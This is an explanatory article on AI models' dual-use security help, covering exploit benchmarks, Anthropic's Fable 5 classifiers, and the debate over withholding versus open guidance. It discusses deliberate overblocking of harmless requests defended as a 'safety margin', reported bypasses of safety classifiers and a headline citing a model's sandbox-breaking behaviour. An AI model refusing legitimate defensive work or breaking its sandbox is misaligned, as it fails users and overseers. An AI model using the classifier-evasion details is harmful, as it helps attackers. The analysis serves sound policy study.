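# Misuse risk from AI guidance on code vulnerabilities and multi-step attacks

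## What separates security guidance from malicious code

Programmers use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find and fix security flaws in code. The same ability can help someone break into another person's computer. A program that encrypts a company's files and displays a ransom demand is easy to recognise as malicious because it has no plausible innocent use. But a model can also supply much of what an intruder needs by doing what looks like ordinary technical work, such as explaining why a piece of code is weak or writing a script that copies files between machines.

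Security specialists call such knowledge and tools dual use because they are useful for both defence and attack. AI developers have to decide how their models should respond to requests for them, usually without knowing who is asking or why.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities, exploits and malware

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting and repair of such flaws, formally defines the term more broadly in *Vulnerability*, as any set of conditions that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Causes include programming errors, careless configuration, poor design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems.

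Programmers tend to make the same mistakes in different products. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of these mistakes called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in software, hardware or a service that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerable code pattern is one type of weakness, a recurring way of writing code that tends to create vulnerabilities. A separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives an identifier to each vulnerability in a particular product. One pattern can account for thousands of vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CWE-89*, a public database page, links 28,436 recorded vulnerabilities to a single CWE entry.

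An exploit is working code, or a working series of steps, that takes advantage of a particular vulnerability. Not every exploit is an attack; some only demonstrate that the vulnerability exists, as CERT/CC notes in *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents*, and such a demonstration often persuades a software maker to fix the bug. Malware is software that adversaries use to compromise a system. Some malware relies on an exploit, but a malicious program that the victim installs by mistake may not need one.

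Whether a program is malware depends mostly on its purpose. One official definition listed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes malware as software that someone has put into a system "for a harmful purpose". This makes malware hard to identify by reading a program, because the code may not reveal what people intend to do with it. Ransomware code usually reveals its purpose, but the code of a tool for controlling computers remotely usually does not, since support staff and intruders can use the same tool.

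### A textbook weakness and its repair

The CWE entry with the 28,436 vulnerabilities is SQL injection, which most introductory security courses cover. Many websites keep their records in a database and retrieve them with commands in a language called SQL. When a customer types in the search box on a shop's website, for example, the program behind it may place the customer's words inside an SQL command and send that command to the database. If the program simply joins the two pieces of text, nothing marks where the programmer's command ends and the customer's words begin. Someone who types fragments of SQL instead of a product name can then change what the command does. MITRE's *CWE-89* lists consequences including reading private records, altering or deleting them, and logging in as another user.

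To fix this, the program sends the database a command with gaps in it and sends the customer's words separately to fill them, so that the database treats those words as data and never as an instruction. Programmers call this a parameterised query or prepared statement. The popular database MySQL introduced it in 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert to software manufacturers from the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies wrote the alert after attackers had used SQL injection in a file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations, two decades after the remedy appeared. They also warned that the common alternative, filtering suspicious characters out of the input, is brittle and that attackers frequently get round it.

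A student could use the two paragraphs above to pass an exam, the maintainer of an old shopping site could use them to look for places where the code inserts customers' input into commands, and an intruder could use them to learn what sort of site to look for. MITRE expects a mixed readership, since it offers one view of the entry for educators and technical writers and another for tool developers, incident responders and penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. It is hard to give the maintainer the useful part while withholding the rest. A guide can tell programmers to use parameterised queries without saying why, but a maintainer who does not know why will struggle to recognise the old code that needs changing.

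With only the explanation, the intruder still has to find a site with the flaw, write an input that works against it, and figure out what to do once inside. Much of the dispute over AI guidance is about how much these remaining steps protect anyone.

How specific the explanation is also matters. Explaining one newly discovered vulnerability in a widely used product that most customers have not yet patched helps an attacker much more than explaining SQL injection, a class of flaw with a well-known fix. In *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay on refusal policy, the AI security company Irregular suggested that a developer might refuse to help exploit a vulnerability published days ago but allow the same help with an old one that most systems have already patched.

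### Three kinds of help

A model that explains a security weakness helps the user understand it. The output is prose, perhaps with a corrected version of the user's own code, and resembles a textbook or a code review.

Help with one step of a task gives the user something to run or follow, such as a script that lists the machines on a network, a program that parses log files, or advice on why a connection keeps failing. Programmers and system administrators routinely ask for this kind of help. Whether it is harmful depends on the larger task, which the model may have no information about. A person can pursue a harmful goal through several requests that each look harmless, a practice known as decomposed misuse.

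Overtly malicious output is text or code whose harmful purpose is clear from the output itself, so a human or automated reviewer can often judge it without other information. Ransomware is the standard example. Irregular observes that non-standard encryption across large parts of a file system typically suggests ransomware rather than a concern for privacy.

Exploit code fits this scheme badly. It is more conspicuous than an explanation or a log parser, because a reader with some training can usually recognize it. But recognizing an exploit doesn't reveal its purpose, since penetration testers write exploits for a living and a demonstration exploit in a bug report helps the software's maker. The same is true of some complete, published tools. Irregular cites Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, as software that both defenders and attackers use regularly. A policy that covers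 only ransomware therefore leaves most of the difficult cases undecided.

### An attack as a chain of stages

Breaking into an organisation usually takes several steps. MITRE publishes a second catalogue, ATT&CK, which describes what intruders do, and defenders use its terms to discuss incidents with each other. The current version lists 15 goals. The early ones include reconnaissance (gathering information for later use) and initial access (getting into the network). Once inside, an intruder may try to keep a foothold, gain higher-level permissions, steal passwords, learn how the network is laid out and move from one machine to another. The late goals include collecting data, taking it away, and what MITRE calls impact, the manipulation or destruction of systems. An intruder can skip some goals and return to others, so "chain" is a useful simplification.

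Few of the stages of an attack need anything that a reader would call malicious code. New administrators start by learning how a network is laid out, remote support staff move between machines, and backups collect files in one place. In May 2023 CISA (2023) and its partners described a Chinese state-sponsored group that relied on this resemblance. The group used the administration tools already on its victims' networks to blend in with routine Windows activity, a technique the agencies call living off the land. The US National Security Agency's press release *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) explains that these attacks are harder to detect and stop because the intruders bring little or no malicious code. CISA's joint guidance, *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, adds that even organisations with fairly mature security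 find it difficult to tell such activity from legitimate behaviour.

These findings about networks apply only partly to language models. A company's defenders can learn what is normal on their own machines and look for departures from it. An AI developer sees only the conversation, not the target's machines, although people sometimes reveal things in conversation that they would never leave in a system log. The network cases do show that competent attackers can make substantial progress with actions that look ordinary individually, so an assistant that helps only with such actions could still be useful to them.

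### The argument and its early history

The case for worrying about guidance, as distinct from malicious code, consists of three claims. The uplift claim is that explanations and help with single steps can make an attacker more capable than available tools and knowledge already do. The detection claim is that requests for such help are harder to recognise as misuse than requests for malicious code. The policy claim is that developers, and perhaps governments, must therefore treat guidance differently from malicious code.

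The policy claim depends on the other two. If guidance adds almost nothing to what attackers can do, undetected misuse hardly matters. If it adds a lot but developers can reliably detect misuse, they can stop attackers without restricting other users. Developers have to choose between helping some attackers and refusing some defenders only when uplift is real and detection is poor. Even then, the claim does not settle whether "differently" should mean more strictly or less strictly.

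OpenAI made an early, cautious official statement of the uplift claim in March 2023 in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a long safety document published when it released the model. Outside experts hired by OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could help someone find, assess and exploit vulnerabilities. They found that it could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough for it to process at once, but that it performed poorly at building exploits for them. It was no improvement on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploitation or moving through a network. It also tended to state falsehoods confidently, which OpenAI considered a significant limitation for this kind of work. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 continued a trend of potentially lowering the cost of "certain steps" of a successful attack, such as writing deceptive emails.

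OpenAI added that it had trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. However, its example of dual use was a request that the released model answered in full. Asked to review a short program, GPT-4 listed five problems, including SQL injection, and suggested a fix for each. Nothing in the answer warranted refusal, but the list would be useful to both a maintainer and an intruder who had obtained a copy of the code.

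(OpenAI also warned that GPT-4 could itself generate vulnerable code, which is a separate problem: there a model harms its own user by accident, and nobody is misusing it.)

A model can give an attacker uplift without providing new knowledge. For the weapons proliferation section of the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, although the information was already public. OpenAI reported no such comparison for cybersecurity, but the finding suggests measuring how much time a model saves an attacker and how much less skill the attacker needs, as well as whether the model reveals secret information.

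*Hacking with AI* (2024), a report from the Atlantic Council think tank, examined each phase of an attack and each type of attacker separately, which makes sense if a model is useful for some steps and useless for others. An essay from the company Irregular the same year explained why malicious requests are hard to detect. A question about a particular kind of memory error might come from a researcher or a state-backed hacking group, and a malicious user can lie about the purpose of a request or split it into parts that each seem benign. Irregular judged that undergraduate-level techniques add little risk because people can easily find them elsewhere, and was concerned instead about expert knowledge. It also argued that, besides simply answering or refusing, a developer can answer and monitor the user, ask for proof of identity first, or refuse and keep monitoring.

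GPT-4 exploited most of the vulnerabilities that researchers gave it descriptions of from public security advisories, the German technology site Heise reported in *GPT-4 reads descriptions of security vulnerabilities and exploits them*. The earlier finding in its system card was that the model could explain vulnerabilities but hardly exploit them.

The larger change came in April 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from general release. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company's last public model had found about 500 such vulnerabilities in open-source software, and Mythos Preview, unlike past models, could also write exploits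 for the vulnerabilities it found.

That contrast is a little too sharp, and two sets of test results from May give a better measure of it. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on two new benchmarks led by outside academics. Both benchmarks start roughly where an explanation ends, giving the model a known vulnerability with its fix or a description and requiring it to produce a working exploit. The first uses 41 fixed vulnerabilities in V8, the component that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Every model could trigger the flaws, but under the same conditions only Mythos Preview turned any of them into full control of the V8 process, succeeding on 21 of the 41. The second covers 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux operating system and other common software. With two hours per attempt and some protections switched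 off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, compared with 15 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

Older models did write some exploits, but only rarely and against easier targets. Cheng and colleagues were measuring a product of their own employer, Anthropic, though the academics behind the V8 benchmark checked the results and transcripts. Cheng's team expected models of similar ability to become widely available within six to twelve months.

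By December 2026 the strongest models could carry out a whole attack in a test environment. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had built a simulated company network named Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the network had been through a security design review and that its builders had planted no way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the institute, reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also notes that conditions favoured the model, because no security team was watching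 the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures their ability rather than what a member of the public can obtain from them.

In 2023 a person who received an explanation from GPT-4 still had to find the skill to use it, because the model could seldom take the next step. The best models now can, and what mainly keeps an ordinary user from that step is the developer's decision to block it. Blocking whole attacks and finished exploits is the comparatively easy part of that decision. The explanations and single steps are harder, because defenders ask for the same things, and there are four main views on what to do about them:

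- Developers should withhold ambiguous security help by default, and accept that they will refuse some legitimate requests.
- Developers should keep security guidance open, since defenders depend on it and attackers can find most of it elsewhere.
- Access should depend on who is asking, with fewer restrictions for users whose identity and work the developer has verified.
- Governments should set the line, and not leave it to companies that compete with one another.

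## The view that ambiguous security help should be withheld by default

Anthropic applied this view in June 2026, when it released one model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strict limits on security work, while a small group of organisations that defend important software got Claude Mythos 5, which didn't have those limits. In the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic conceded that Fable's safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would catch some harmless requests. It preferred to release the model quickly and loosen the safeguards later.

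### Why refuse a request that is probably harmless?

A developer usually cannot tell from a security request whether it comes from an attacker, and the user's explanation is little help. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading models refused a task or carried it out depending only on how the user introduced it. A rule that relies on the stated purpose mostly stops attackers who disclose their intent.

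Many requests therefore stay ambiguous however carefully a model reads them, and the developer has to decide how to treat them as a group. If the possible harm is large enough, refusing them all does less damage on average than helping. Suppose that helping one attacker does 1,000 times as much damage as refusing one legitimate user. Refusal is then the less damaging policy whenever more than about one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, so a developer would refuse a type of request even if 99.8% of the people making it meant no harm.

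That ratio is made up. A real developer would have to guess it, and there is some reason to guess high. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, so the typical attack understates the harm one missed request could do. Anthropic used the same reasoning in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, where it defended blocking many legitimate biology requests by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic.

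This calculation counts only damage that the attacker could not have done without the model. The argument is therefore strongest for the most capable models, which may find vulnerabilities that nobody else has found. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, a progress report on the programme that gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, describes one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that show a website is genuine, making a fake bank site look real to customers. Defenders found this vulnerability first, and wolfSSL now has a patch. More recently, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that an unnamed security firm had told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried missed one in six of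 the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found.

Anthropic also tries to limit how much each refusal affects legitimate users. When Fable 5 blocks a security request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, although that average includes sessions from the many people who never ask about security. Since August, business customers have also been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive only the findings and suggested fixes. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that this carries much less risk than letting people instruct the model directly.

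One objection is that if a few capable attackers do most of the damage, they are also the most likely to get round the safeguards. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media, in *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, that such protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades", unlikely to stop attackers with time, money and motivation. Anthropic largely accepts this. It thinks complete prevention is probably impossible and aims to make getting round the safeguards slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they do it on a large scale. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way past Fable 5's classifiers, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Withholding help probably does little more than delay the best-resourced attackers.

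### Anthropic's four categories

Fable 5's main protection is a set of safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. In early July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories of security work it trains the classifiers to tell apart (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Prohibited use includes ransomware and other malware, sabotage of physical equipment, hiding from security software, and moving stolen data out of a network. Anthropic puts an activity in this category if it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. But defenders regularly use some of these techniques, including evading detection, and Anthropic blocks them anyway because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

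High-risk dual use covers penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining higher-level permissions, moving from machine to machine, and testing the security of industrial equipment, telephone networks or payment systems. Anthropic separates this work from prohibited use because professionals do it every day. Whether it is legal depends on who is doing it and whether the system's owner has agreed, and the text of a request cannot establish either. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block the whole category until the company has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

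Low-risk dual use is work that tends to serve defence, such as listing the services a system exposes to the public internet. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a precaution.

Benign use has almost no potential for abuse. It includes writing secure code, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, running IT systems, and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic does not want the classifiers to block any of this, and regards a block here as a likely false refusal (the refusal of a legitimate request).

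These boundaries are sensible descriptions of activities, but some are hard to apply. For example, living off the land is prohibited and general IT administration is listed as benign, but the two can look the same even to a network's own defenders.

### Finding vulnerabilities

Anthropic classifies a search for vulnerabilities as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find the same vulnerability, and as low-risk if they could. It calls the high-risk category "high-uplift vulnerability finding". Fixing a vulnerability that someone has already identified, asking about historical vulnerabilities, and discussing security practices that schools, textbooks or Wikipedia cover are all classified as benign.

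A student who wants to understand SQL injection is making a benign request. Searching an old shopping site's code for SQL injection flaws is low-risk, because many existing tools can find them. Writing a working exploit against the site is high-risk.

The case for withholding help depends on who gains from an answer. If many models can find a vulnerability, attackers can probably find it too, and a refusal mainly stops the owner from fixing it. But if only one model can find it, an answer may show an attacker a flaw that no defender knows about. Anthropic accepts that even ordinary vulnerability finding sometimes helps attackers, who can build exploits from public reports or by studying a patch, so it blocks automatic exploit generation separately.

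Under this rule, the same request can change category over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards that month and made it find Log4Shell, the failure would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour scores zero on Anthropic's draft scale for grading such failures.

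The rule is harder to apply to a live conversation. When a user asks a model to check a file, neither the user nor a classifier screening the request can predict whether the model will find a beginner's mistake or a vulnerability that experts have missed for twenty years. Classifiers can also block an answer that the model has started to produce, which helps, but they must then determine immediately whether another model would have found the same thing.

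### The safety margin

No classifier perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so the developer has to choose which mistakes to make more often. In simplified form, the classifier scores how dangerous each request looks and blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer sets.

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 security requests in a day, ten of them from attackers. With a high threshold, it stops seven of the ten and wrongly blocks 50 legitimate requests. It misses the other three because the attackers worded them to resemble routine work. Lowering the threshold stops two of those three but also blocks similar routine requests, raising false refusals to 500. Lowering it again to stop the last one might raise them to 3,000. The first change adds 225 false refusals for each attacker stopped, and the second would add 2,500. How far to lower the threshold depends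 on the ratio of harms in the earlier calculation.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks for this reason. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also limits the harm from some bypasses, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only the margin, where most tasks are harmless, and would need a much stronger bypass to get help with an attack. After a dispute in June over one such bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it, accepting that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

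A developer can also improve the classifier to block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If they are, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary and resulted from the classifier's inaccuracy.

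### Scoring the content of a request

Anthropic's categories leave the weighing of attack against defence mostly implicit. In February 2026, Linder and colleagues, most of them at Irregular, published a framework that makes it explicit by rating each request on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater judges | Lowest to highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | Almost none to near-full automation |
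| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow, assuming a hostile user | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer shows | Non-expert to expert with ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such a request | Extremely rare to extremely common |

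An AI that checks a program for common vulnerabilities, for example, contributes minimally to an attack. It contributes meaningfully if it also writes exploits for the vulnerabilities it finds, and it automates nearly the whole attack if it then finds targets and attacks them.

The contribution and complexity ratings together indicate how much the answer raises the chance of a successful attack, and the offensive risk rating indicates how bad that attack would be. The developer weighs these against the benefit to a defender and the number of defenders who ask. Complexity affects both the risk and the benefit, because expert help lets a novice do more, whether in attacking a system or protecting it.

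The framework doesn't require anyone to guess what the user intends. The experts who developed it rated sample requests while ignoring the stated purpose. They then looked for pairs with identical ratings that seemed to deserve different treatment, and revised the dimensions until they could find no obvious ones. The resulting ratings can separate requests that a list of attack techniques groups together. Linder and colleagues compare two requests about making software start automatically, one on Windows and one on a brand of network equipment. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue puts both under the same technique, but raters judged the Windows request to be low risk with a common legitimate use, and the other to be riskier, rarer and dependent on expert knowledge.

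Linder and colleagues offer three sample policies without recommending any, so their framework does not itself favour withholding. The strictest policy allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate, and they say it is certain to be overly restrictive. The policies differ, for example, on a fairly uncommon request that would accomplish a meaningful part of a medium-risk attack, needs a practitioner's skill and has a moderate defensive benefit. The most permissive policy allows it and the other two do not. A developer still has to decide how much risk to accept, but outsiders can see that decision and dispute it.

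The ratings are expert judgements, and the experts sometimes disagreed, for instance over how much skill one data-extraction task required. They found the frequency of legitimate use especially subjective. Linder and colleagues have no automatic way to produce the ratings, and a developer handling millions of requests would need one.

They admit a more basic limitation, which is that the framework scores each request in isolation. They cite as an example an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Requests in such a campaign can each score low but together supply decisive parts of an attack. They therefore call judging single requests necessary but not sufficient. A wider safety margin would catch some of these requests, but not those that look like everyday programming.

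### Keeping track of what other models can do

Linder and colleagues measure complexity against human experience, so a rating stays the same as other models improve. Anthropic's rule on vulnerability finding uses other models as its benchmark, so the company has to keep checking what those models can do.

A developer can test whether other models are able to find a particular vulnerability. Anthropic did this in June with the vulnerabilities from the disputed bypass, and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. But Anthropic made this comparison during a roughly two-week review after Fable 5 had already answered, and a classifier has to decide while the user waits.

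General comparisons are less conclusive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits. The best models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark it could locate for finding vulnerabilities, so it looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 organisations had recorded. In May the number was 262% above its 2025 level. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model rather than more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier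 tools.

Even the claim that a model "can find" a vulnerability is ambiguous. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, who works at AISLE, which runs a competing system for finding vulnerabilities, gave eight cheaper models the code containing a vulnerability that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted it. When he showed six models a corrected version, only one recognised in every run that the vulnerability was gone. Because Fort had already isolated the relevant code, which is a large part of the work, his results do not show that those models could have searched the whole system unaided.

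However, Fort argues that a good surrounding system can narrow the search, and that cheap models can make up for lower ability by searching everywhere. If he is right, a well-organised attacker can find more with rival models than a quick test of them suggests. A developer relying on such a test would withhold from defenders vulnerabilities that attackers could already discover.

The baseline also changes quickly. By mid-May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, outside testing suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding bugs and writing exploits (Axios, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). In June, Epoch AI concluded that the ordinary GPT-5.5 was still well behind Mythos Preview at exploits, and that some earlier comparisons had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. Whether a rival had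 caught up therefore depended on the model versions and tasks tested.

By November the measured gap in finding vulnerabilities was modest. On Anthropic's test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%, a difference of about 150 vulnerabilities. The security firm's figure of one in six also means that at least one other leading model found the remaining five in six. High-uplift findings may well be the most dangerous, but on this evidence they are a minority of what the best model finds, and a developer cannot identify them in advance.

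All this limits how long withholding can help. Anthropic described its restricted release as a window in which defenders could find and fix vulnerabilities before similar models spread. The window is less useful if repairs are slow, and Anthropic said in its own progress report that the bottleneck was the human capacity to sort and report bugs. Anthropic also doesn't control how long the window lasts. If another company releases a model that finds the same vulnerabilities for anyone who asks, Anthropic's rule gives it reason to stop blocking requests to find them, whether or not defenders have finished the repairs.

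## The view that security guidance should stay open

Supporters of this view want models to explain a weakness, repair it and test the repair for anyone who asks. They made their case most publicly in June 2026, after the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a reported bypass and Anthropic took both models offline. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read the report of the bypass at Anthropic's request to assess it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report.

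### Finding, fixing and testing

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published on 14 June, Moussouris argued that the report did not describe a bypass. The models had repaired flawed code, and the researchers had then worked by hand to get scripts that tested the repairs. Security teams find, fix and test flaws this way every day, and she considered help with it "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". She also argued that a developer could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

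Whether she is right about removal depends on how programmers test a security patch. The test has to trigger the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, also require that the sign of the flaw not appear in a harmless comparison run. For the shopping site with the SQL injection flaw, the test needs an input that changes the database command, and an intruder could try the same input on other shops.

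Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, ask everyone who reports a security bug for a reproducer, meaning a way to trigger the bug (*Security bugs*, Linux kernel documentation). Without one, they cannot tell whether a fix works. If a model refused to write reproducers, people reporting bugs would have to write them without the model's help.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, makes a similar point in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). A demonstration that a flaw is real can give attackers a blueprint, but it also helps a security team understand what to protect. Stamos added that only the Mythos models could develop such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap in May between triggering a flaw and exploiting it. A developer could therefore help everyone test repairs and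 still block finished exploits. Moussouris's argument about removal applies only to the tests.

She accepts some limits. When Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter classifier, she complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the classifier interrupted routine coding and debugging, but she wanted to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders or drive up computing costs. She also wrote that the danger comes from the bugs, not from what the models can do, since a bug stays in the software whether or not a model agrees to look for it. But an unknown bug does no harm until an attacker finds it, so her argument holds only if attackers will find the bug even when the model refuses to help them.

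### The open letter to the Commerce Secretary

Stamos organised an open letter, which Moussouris signed, to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, asking the government to lift the controls. The letter is dated 14 June, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The signatories also asked that any future AI regulation rest on scientific evidence, a democratic process and transparent enforcement, and restrict no more than public safety requires.

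Their main reason was that the Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at this work, as SC Media quotes the letter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all do what had alarmed the government. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that the signatories did not dispute that the models could write working exploits. But they regarded reviewing code for security as defensive, and argued that programmers need AI to fix flaws in new code and decades of old code before adversaries find them. They also thought the Chinese government probably had more capable models than those Chinese companies had published.

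Axios counted just over 40 signatures on the letter on the evening of 14 June. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, later put the number at 76, and SC Media counted 126 in the week beginning 15 June. By then the signatories included at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. Some of the best known were Paul Vixie, a computer scientist, Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the code-testing company Veracode, Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer.

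Some critics in the industry were unconvinced by the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the controls, accused some signatories of playing down offensive abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, said that the letter's statements contradicted each other. The tension is real, because if other models do the same work, defenders lose little without Fable 5, but if Fable 5 is much better than the others, attackers would benefit from it too.

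The SANS Institute argues that sophisticated attackers had already combined several models into capable systems, so controls mostly slow down defenders who rely on one supervised model and may be less able to build such a system. This explains how the same model could be more useful to defenders than to attackers, but plenty of attackers can't build such systems either. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that published knowledge most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves, a group that includes both small companies' IT departments and moderately competent criminals.

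Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that withholding something is pointless because somebody else will release it. If everyone reasoned that way, nobody would withhold anything, so they suggest asking what decision the whole field should adopt. American developers could conceivably agree on such a decision, but it is harder to see how their agreement would cover Kimi, which anyone can download and run.

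### Why security researchers publish flaws

The premise that attackers will find a bug anyway comes from an older dispute over what people should do with vulnerabilities they discover. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details immediately, which warns users and pressures the software's maker to act, but also warns attackers. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice that evolved over three decades according to *FLARE-AI* (2026). The finder tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, and the details come out afterwards. The length of the wait still depends on policy. In the Linux kernel documentation, the default is about seven days from report to disclosure.

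Keeping a flaw secret protects users only if attackers don't find it independently. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe summarise, contrasted open-source software with a minefield. An army can learn little from outsiders about where it buried its mines, so it gains nothing by publishing a map. Software flaws, however, are hard to keep secret, and programmers who learn of one can fix it.

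Shevlane and Dafoe add that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates deliver it to users easily. They also argue that attackers are fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, because finding a software vulnerability is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. They conclude that publication often improves security, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. As a counterexample, they cite a 2003 paper that explained how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

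Publishing vulnerabilities carries risk even in software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites earlier research finding that attacks on a vulnerability can increase by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. Security researchers accepted this risk because disclosure also led to fixes.

### A private answer is not a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against borrowing the case for openness from software security. They were writing about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. A software update can't protect readers from fake news. Security guidance is much closer to the original case of software flaws, because someone can usually fix the software it concerns.

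Disclosing a flaw helps defenders because the software's maker and users hear about it, but a model normally gives its answer to one person. If an attacker has a model search some code and keeps the result private, the maker doesn't learn of the flaw and so doesn't fix it. This problem arises with newly discovered vulnerabilities, but not with general explanations of SQL injection, which are already public.

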